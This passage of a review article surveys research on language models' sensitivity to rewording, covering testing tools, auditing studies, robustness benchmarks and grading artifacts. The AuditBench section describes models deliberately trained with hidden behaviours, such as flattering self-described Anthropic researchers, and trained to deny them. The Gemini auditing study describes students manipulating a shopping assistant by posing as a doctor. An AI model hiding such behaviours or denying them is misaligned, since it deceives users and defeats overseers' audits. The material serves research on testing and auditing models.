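| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the table doesn't show how the products did on average. But a model can score well on held-out data and still do badly on one of these tests. BERT, a research model they tested alongside the products, was right on 91.5% of the held-out film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the sentences built like the one about the awful plane.

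Microsoft's team had already tested its classifier much more thoroughly than researchers usually test theirs. The team used public benchmarks and its own collections of negations and emojis, and it had gone through many rounds of fixing bugs found by staff or customers. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a CheckList session of about five hours, where it thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and complaints like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it hadn't known about, even in abilities it already had benchmarks for. But the study doesn't report how many, and no comparison group spent five hours testing without CheckList, so some of the bugs might have turned up in any session that long.

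In a controlled study, eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six got short descriptions of the abilities to test, and six got both the descriptions and the template tools. Unaided testers covered an average of 3.2 abilities and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as at least worth investigating. The descriptions accounted for most of the improvement, raising these averages to 7.5 abilities and 5.5 bugs. Adding the template tools increased the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs rose only to 6.2, a difference well within the variation between testers.

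Participants had little time and wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study doesn't measure how well CheckList helps people find oversensitivity bugs with invariance tests. Participants also rated the severity of the bugs they found, from 1 for "not a bug" to 5 for a bug that no model in production should have. A new rater gave nearly the same totals, so the ratings don't just reflect participants overrating their own finds. But this agreement doesn't show whether users would ever run into the bugs.

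### A language model that proposes tests

Even with a list of abilities, a tester has to think of examples that fail. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to suggest such examples. A person starts with a few tests on a topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3, usually with those closest to failing at the end, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and shows the person the ones that fail most clearly. The person accepts the valid ones, sorts them into topics and asks for more, and the accepted tests go into the next prompt.

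Each round of suggestions can get closer to a failure. One tester started with "This is not good", which the sentiment classifier labeled as not positive with full confidence. GPT-3 then suggested "I didn't think the pizza was any good", and the classifier's confidence that this was positive was 28%. Two accepted suggestions later, the classifier labeled "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive with 94% confidence.

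Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing used AdaTest and CheckList to look for bugs in Microsoft's sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used here to complete sentences. They had eight minutes per task. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, and someone found fewer with it only once.

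The AdaTest testers also found failures in topics where CheckList had found almost none. In the 2020 CheckList suite, Microsoft's classifier had failed 4% of the tests on clearly positive statements and 0% of those on negated positive ones. The testers discovered that it labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral. This is an oversensitivity bug triggered by a very ordinary sentence.

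Simple tests also missed a fairness bug. All three commercial classifiers had passed CheckList tests such as "I am a black woman", which they correctly classified as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this didn't make the products fair, only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Ribeiro and Lundberg later gave AdaTest some of the tests that hadn't revealed such failures, and its first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's classifier rated as negative.

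AdaTest also helped people with no technical background. Twenty-four Americans, half progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would classify as toxic. They found ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an interface that only showed the model's classification as they typed. They always used the simpler interface first, so practice may explain part of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

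The participants could write only statements they would consider appropriate to post themselves, so this study is closer to real use than the others. When they wrote for the opposite political side, they had to imagine what its members would post. Six other participants then checked whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by members of their side about twice as often as statements by people pretending to belong to it. A testing team may therefore be poor at guessing how users unlike its members write. The study did not measure how often people actually post such statements.

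Ribeiro and Lundberg also describe a team that was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to look for bugs and GPT-3 to write training data to fix them. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found many new bugs and some they thought were already fixed. For instance, the model still treated "John will wait for the decision" as a task. The team's CheckList tests had checked that changing a name didn't change the model's prediction, but had never replaced a name with "I". The model failed when "Karen will implement the feature" became "I will implement the feature".

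### Where testers choose to look

The controlled AdaTest studies gave people a topic and a few tests to start from. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave testers more choice in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. Their version, AdaTest++, lets testers ask the language model for particular kinds of test in plain English. Six practitioners at a technology company used it for 30 minutes each. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias, and three tested a question-answering bot based on GPT-3 for false answers. They found 0.83 failures per minute, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in earlier studies with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. These rates come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

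The six testers created 27 topics, and only 2 overlapped. One tester asked the bot simple arithmetic questions because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby. Since the six mostly tested different things, another tester would probably have found failures that they missed.

Testers of the question-answering bot also couldn't always tell whether an answer was a failure. They saved an average of 19.6 tests as failures and marked another 6.3 as "not sure". In one uncertain case, the bot answered that the iPhone would be better than an Android phone for someone looking for features and functionality.

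*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study on a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers asked 71 students, most without red-teaming experience, to provoke failures in a shopping assistant based on the model. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without it, and about half started with the assistance. One AI assistant suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. Most of the students' methods were attempts to manipulate the shopping assistant, for example by claiming to be a doctor. In one method, which was close to an invariance test, the student sent the same request while changing only a detail about the shopper, and compared the recommendations.

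On average, 4.0% of a student's messages succeeded without assistance and 14.2% succeeded with it. But 35 of the 71 students had no success in either condition, so a developer who hired one of the 71 at random would have had about an even chance of getting someone who found no faults in the shopping assistant. Each student tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with assistance and 2.5 without it. The group as a whole tried every kind in both conditions, so having many testers produced the same variety as the AI suggestions.

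The suggestions also influenced what people thought of next. One student started writing prompts in the same style as the AI's, and another wondered whether seeing examples early on had limited their thinking. But messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when they had access to suggestions (12.9%) than when they didn't (4.4%). Park and colleagues note that this comparison can't prove that the students learned from the suggestions.

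The students relied heavily on the AI when judging failures. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 replies, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. But by the researchers' count, only 51 of the 310 messages provoked the failure they were aimed at. Some of the other flags may have been correct for different reasons, but students complained that the AI flagged harmless replies. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Because the students approved nearly everything, their review did little to filter out false alarms, which were already common in the automated searches.

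### Looking for faults that researchers planted

None of these studies could measure what share of the model's bugs the testers had found, because nobody knew how many it had. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, and others favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the versions not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The auditor, an AI agent based on Anthropic's small 2025 model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

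The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, then had the model under test continue them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the versions that were hardest to audit, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs, averaged across the tools.

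Behaviours that showed up in ordinary replies, such as flattery, were easy to find, but one that appeared only with certain users was much harder. Some versions of the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these versions and 14 of 16 on another, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic. An oversensitivity bug that only one phrasing triggers is similarly hard to find, since a tester who never uses that phrasing has no reason to suspect the bug.

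Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, easily interpreted part of the model, while faults that arise naturally may be more spread out. A stronger auditor might find more than Haiku 4.5 did. People have also done well at this kind of task. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

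Some tools made the agent perform worse. When it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that tries many scenarios on a model, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than with chat alone. In runs where it read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Like some of Park's students, the agent followed the suggestions and explored less on its own.

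Petri's results also depend on the material it is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested it with either a codebase or transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. In some cases Petri elicited less of the behaviour being tested for when it had the codebase, and the transcripts brought no convincing benefit. Two audits of the same model with the same auditor can therefore give different estimates of how often that model misbehaves.

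## Controlled experiments that reword test questions for current models

Automated searches and human testers look for rewordings that make a model fail, so their results don't show how common such failures are. To measure that, researchers reword every question in a fixed test in the same way and compare the model's scores before and after. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, FormatSpread, in which trivial formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 20 models of that time on thousands of reworded instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%.

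Leading models of 2025 and 2026 show much smaller swings, but their answers still depend on wording.

### Which edits cost accuracy

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* covers an unusually wide range of edits. Researchers at Meta took six multiple-choice benchmarks, with questions ranging from school science to graduate-level physics and logic puzzles. They ran eight models on them: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and six freely downloadable models from the Llama and Qwen families. They then repeated the tests with fifteen perturbations, one at a time, in four groups:

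- Word-level edits add typos or spaces, delete common words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the question, changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure or whatever it likes.

The researchers counted an edit as harmless if the right answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to answer it. To check this, they used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 original and edited questions for the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. It found five failures, or 0.2%. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for instance, could change the logic of a question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of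 the time. Tran's LLM judge, which applied a stricter standard, had accepted only 74% of word-level edits.

This table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for some of the edits, averaged over the six benchmarks. A negative number means the model did better after the edit.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Accuracy with no edit, %) | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 |
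| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.5 | −0.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −3.2 |

The two commercial models lose far more accuracy from typos and runs of extra spaces than from padding. The small Llama model shows the opposite pattern, and a few quotation marks at each end of the prompt halve its accuracy. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, therefore doesn't apply to either commercial model.

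The typo figures also come from text in which each word has, by default, a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few people make that many. When the researchers varied the number of typos for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as the number rose, so one or two typos would probably reduce it much less.

Free paraphrases are closer to how a careful user might rephrase a question, and they made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. This is encouraging, but a language model wrote the paraphrases. Language models tend to standardise phrasing, and the researchers point out that this may make a question easier. People's own wording doesn't necessarily have that effect.

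GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it ran with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it reasons very little before answering. Every edit except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, including putting spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 or Qwen3 32B. The researchers chose this setting because many testers use it to save computing costs, and they treat the results as a lower limit on how well GPT-5 can do on edited questions. The results also vary a lot between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

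They tested the effect of step-by-step reasoning only on Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, deleted words and extra spaces. The edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. These figures pool all the questions instead of averaging over benchmarks, so they don't match the table. Reasoning raised accuracy on both the original and edited questions, but it only reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 graded the quality of the written reasoning and gave slightly lower marks on the edited questions, so the edits seem to interfere with the reasoning as well.

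Users can make several kinds of mistakes at once, and the effects can compound. When the researchers applied two edits in a row to general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 8B's performance fell by up to about 45%, far more than with any single edit. The order of the two edits also mattered.

Edits affect some models more than others, so they can also change which model scores highest. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A developer who picks a model by its score on one wording of a benchmark may pick one that just happens to do well on that wording.

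The largest drops came from a programming test, where Qwen3 32B solved 37.2% of the original problems but an average of 0.9% after word-level edits. The model copied the broken words into its programs and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. This probably shouldn't count as oversensitivity, because the prompts in this test are partly code, where a misplaced space is a real change.

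### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model can get a question wrong because it is hard or because of how someone worded it. *Brittlebench* separates the two with a standard piece of statistics. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, recorded for every question under every wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for each question) + average of (variance of Y within each question).

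The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within the question |
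|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For zeros and ones with average p, the variance is p(1 − p). Half of the sixteen answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The four question averages differ from the overall average of 0.5 by 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, so their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.25, and the brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%.

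The model in this example scores exactly 50% under every wording, although half of the questions change between right and wrong.

The real scores were around 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. The score is a share of total variance, so it can be high even when the total is small. Suppose a model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one right under half of the wordings. Its total variance is 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005, and the part within questions is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025, so its brittleness score is about 50% even though only one question is unstable. The same effect helps explain why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that is easy for modern models. The researchers read this as a sign that the models have nearly outgrown the test.

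The wording share is also an upper limit, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and so couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Harsher edits would raise the score without any change in the model, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same edits.

### Changes that cancel out

Faghih and colleagues looked at individual answers in a setting closer to chat, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, on facts and mathematics. They also removed the randomness from the models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that were too similar to the original or had changed its meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of original and paraphrase, and agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the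 same thing, depending on the dataset.

The researchers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording, and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common mark across all wordings. But for 13.9% of the questions, the most common mark differed from the mark for the original wording, and 29.7% of the questions received at least two different marks. On another test, the overall accuracy of one small Qwen model did not change, but the mark changed for 23% of the questions.

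Some of these changes matter less than others, since a model counts as inconsistent even if it gives a wrong answer under one wording and declines to answer under another. On grade-school mathematics, where declining wasn't a separate category, GPT-4.1's grade changed on only 3.1% of the questions. Faulty paraphrases or grading errors could explain part of that figure, but are unlikely to explain all of the 13.9% on SimpleQA. In a comparison of six Qwen 3 models, the larger ones were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering.

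Averages can also hide differences between topics. Chataigner and colleagues used their AUGMENT system to test nine small open models with five specific kinds of paraphrase: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. Averaged over the five kinds, relative accuracy on their social-bias benchmark changed by less than 2% for every model. But for Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the nine, switching between active and passive voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Unrestricted paraphrases had smaller effects, lowering accuracy by 3.5% on the disability questions and raising it by 0.2% on the sexual orientation questions.

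A developer who checked only the overall average would therefore miss that the model had become less accurate on questions about disabled people. But the voice changes were the least reliable paraphrases in the study. The generating models often failed to change the voice or made other edits too, and human checkers accepted only 43% of the paraphrases that had passed the automatic filter. The opposite shifts may be real effects of wording, but it isn't clear that the switch between active and passive voice caused them.

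The shifts were larger on general knowledge. Accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% with a change of voice, and accuracy on econometrics rose by 5.6% when synonyms replaced some words. These subjects have only about a hundred questions each, so a few changed answers can shift accuracy by a large percentage. Splitting results by topic reveals problems that an average hides, but leaves fewer questions for measuring each one.

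### Getting it right every time

A benchmark score gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly on one attempt. Someone building an automated system also needs to know how likely the model is to be right every time, including when the next user asks for something slightly different. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models with 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might rename the people involved, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture.

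The researchers, who work at Google, ran each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with six right answers scores 1. With five right answers it scores 5/15, or a third, because only five of the fifteen possible groups of four avoid the wrong answer. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts gives the family's score, which is the chance that all sixteen attempts succeed. This is a severe measure. A model that gives 23 right answers in a family's 24 runs has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a family score of 33%.

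The next table compares the measured results with what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of failing.

| Model | Right on a single try | Sixteen right, if errors were independent | Sixteen right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
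| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and on average they got all sixteen tries right in 85.8% of families. If errors were independent, a model with 98% single-try accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). The models did better than this because their errors are concentrated in a few families.

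The failures are concentrated mostly in single prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts at a prompt right, and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. These figures are nearly equal, so the model either always solved or always failed almost every prompt, and it always failed only about a dozen of the 544. Prompts in the same family failed together only slightly more often than chance would predict. If the four prompts in a family were independent, the chance of getting every attempt in the family right would be 0.975⁴, or about 90%, which is close to the measured 92.4%.

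Models that fail a task typically solve three versions of it reliably and make errors on the fourth. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had exactly one prompt that produced errors. Success on three versions therefore gives testers little evidence that a model will solve the next.

The variants in a family don't always ask the same question. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colours of all the vowels in a different picture. The right answer changes, and one version may be harder. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three prompts combined. Because so many models from different companies failed it, the variant is probably harder in some way the researchers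 didn't intend. The family score therefore combines oversensitivity with differences in difficulty and random variation between runs.

More than half of the prompts include an image, and misreading the image accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The top nine models got all sixteen attempts right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images, so the overall figures are too pessimistic for a system that handles only text. About 8% of the wrong answers came from a fault closer to overstability, where the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that made the question different.

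The researchers also kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so the results don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, and they still made mistakes on them. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on their one attempt.

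More reasoning helped much more here than in *Brittlebench*, at least for some models. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its sixteen-out-of-sixteen rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well overall at either setting. The two experiments measured different things. Kelly and colleagues counted every kind of mistake, and reasoning prevents many that are unrelated to wording. *Brittlebench* measured only the extra mistakes that an edit caused, and for Claude Opus 4.5 most of those remained with more reasoning.

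### When a changed answer affects a diagnosis

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded medical exam questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several models trained on medical text. One question described a 72-year-old long-term smoker with a productive cough, breathlessness, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when given the original wording, but when the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that needs different treatment.

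Replacing words with synonyms left the diagnosis unchanged but broke the output format. The prompt had asked for the diagnosis under the fixed label "answer", but the model now put it under "My answer is". A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but a hospital program searching for the label "answer" would not find the diagnosis.

The size of such effects varies across the earlier studies that Alkaeed reviews. In one, changing the order of the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8% on a mix of general and medical questions. In another, GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed the same after three changes to the characters.

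This is weak evidence about current systems. The models are several generations old, and a single changed diagnosis doesn't show how often rewording changes one. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", but auscultation is listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument. The case for testing medical systems with reworded questions depends more on the harm a wrong diagnosis can do than on good measurements of how often wording causes one.

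### Why models react to wording

Models receive text as tokens, and a typo or an extra space can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *Brittlebench* notes that two versions of a question can look the same to a person but consist of completely different tokens. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 lost several points to typos and runs of spaces but almost none to paraphrases, which use ordinary words.

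When a model fails a question, it often seems to have the information it needs but to retrieve it from only some phrasings. Faghih and colleagues found that models frequently failed a question in its original wording but answered at least one paraphrase correctly. In some cases, counting a question as solved if any wording worked raised the share of solved questions by about 30 percentage points. More attempts also mean more chances for a lucky guess, but luck is unlikely to explain many correct answers to obscure factual questions.

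Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to trace this inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model uses the last one to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the model gives to the right answer. If the hidden states are close together, then approximately

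|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Here ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is the distance between the hidden states. The gradient g describes how the log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and ‖g‖ is its length. The formula approximates the model with a straight line around h₀, then uses the fact that the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths.

Suppose ‖g‖ is 0.1 and the distance is 5. The log probabilities can then differ by at most 0.5, so one probability can be at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the other. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% under one wording, the probability under the other could be anywhere from 18% to 49%. That difference may be enough to make another answer the most likely one. If the distance were zero, the two probabilities would be equal.

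Liu and Chu measured both quantities in small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They say that nothing in training a language model to predict the next token makes it treat two equivalent prompts as one.

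They also found that the template around a question usually influenced the model's scores for the next token more than the question itself did. This fits the large effect that padding had on the smaller open models in *Brittlebench*.

A high limit, however, allows the probabilities to differ but doesn't make them differ. The approximation also works only when the hidden states are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too large for it. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. They evidently did not scale the language models' hidden states, so part of the growth in distance may come from those states getting longer rather than from the prompts diverging in meaning.

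For more direct evidence, they changed the hidden states themselves, forcing the states for two equivalent prompts to be identical at a chosen layer. The model's sensitivity fell consistently. Some reduction was inevitable, since the later layers then received more similar inputs. The experiment does confirm that these hidden states carry the difference between wordings, and it gives researchers a place to intervene. It doesn't explain why one harmless rewording changes an answer while another doesn't, which a tester would need to know to predict the next bug.

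## Checks on whether the reported failures are real

A changed answer is evidence of an oversensitivity bug only if the rewording kept the meaning, the grader graded both answers accurately, and the model would not have changed its answer if asked the original question again. Some of the highest published failure rates fall sharply when researchers check these conditions. But some of the sensitivity remains, and consistency tests miss some serious faults.

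### Rewordings that changed the meaning

Around 2019, several research teams wrote programs that replace words in a text with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, re-examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose developers had reported high success rates against classifiers of film and restaurant reviews. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each edit preserved the meaning, and set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One TextFooler edit turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might well also judge the edited review to be negative.

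Earlier studies also used human judges, but often asked them only how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It accepted a synonym only if both the word and the whole sentence scored very close to the original on automatic measures, and it rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The average ratings rose to about 4. The share of inputs on which the program fooled the classifier fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

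This shows how much a success rate depends on the limits. TextFooler had reported a higher rate than GeneticAttack, yet GeneticAttack's search did slightly better when both had to follow the same rules. The other failures may not all have been false alarms, because such strict limits also exclude some good rewordings. Some real bugs also remained under these limits. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" still changed the verdict.

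The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues' program proposed in 2018 had a milder form of the same problem, since experts rejected more than half of those for visual questions. A tester can avoid most of these disputes by using very simple edits. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in the characters' names or in the format of a number, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". The answers are numbers, so they are also easy to grade. However, these edits cover very few of the ways people rephrase questions.

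### Graders that mark a right answer wrong

Many benchmarks use rigid grading rules. A program may search the model's reply for an exact string, or it may skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. With either method, a new prompt can lower the score merely by changing how the model expresses the right answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way answers are graded. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates for the instructions. They compared the usual grading rules with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across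 templates was 28 percentage points under the usual rules and half a point with the LLM judge.

The models' rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they report in the text that the average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.87. Their results table gives the starting value as 0.59, so the improvement may be smaller.

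Better rules can work as well as an LLM judge. For one mathematics benchmark, the correlation was 0.96 whether the researchers used an LLM judge or a program that recognises when two expressions are equal.

Their criticism applies to some recent evidence. Tran lists twelve ARC-Challenge questions on which an edit a user could make by accident turned a right answer into a wrong one. The answer options stayed the same, and a separate model judged that each edit kept the meaning. But Tran graded the answers by comparing probabilities, so some of these flips might disappear if the model wrote out its answers.

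### Judges that are sensitive to wording

Rewording an LLM judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of prompts, the judge had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one wording and "accurate" under the other. Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each wording. The researchers could then subtract the disagreement between verdicts on identical prompts from the disagreement between verdicts on differently worded ones.

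| Judge's task | Extra disagreement after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated anything under 2 points as unimportant in practice. Only the first two results are clearly above that limit once the analysis accounts for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike. The coherence figure is so high partly because ratings can shift slightly on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the figure fell to 7.4 points. They acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions require the same judgement.

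*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. This is weaker evidence because the study used two small OpenAI models as judges and ten questions. The judges chose between answers of nearly equal quality, so a majority of 20 votes could easily change by chance.

Neither study overturns the result of Hua and colleagues, who gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates. Sensitivity to those instructions therefore wouldn't make the scores vary between templates. The judge was also given the correct answer, which makes grading much easier than rating coherence. When they replaced it with a judge from another company, the scores on ARC-Challenge barely changed. Sensitive judges are a bigger problem when two laboratories word their grading instructions differently and then compare scores.

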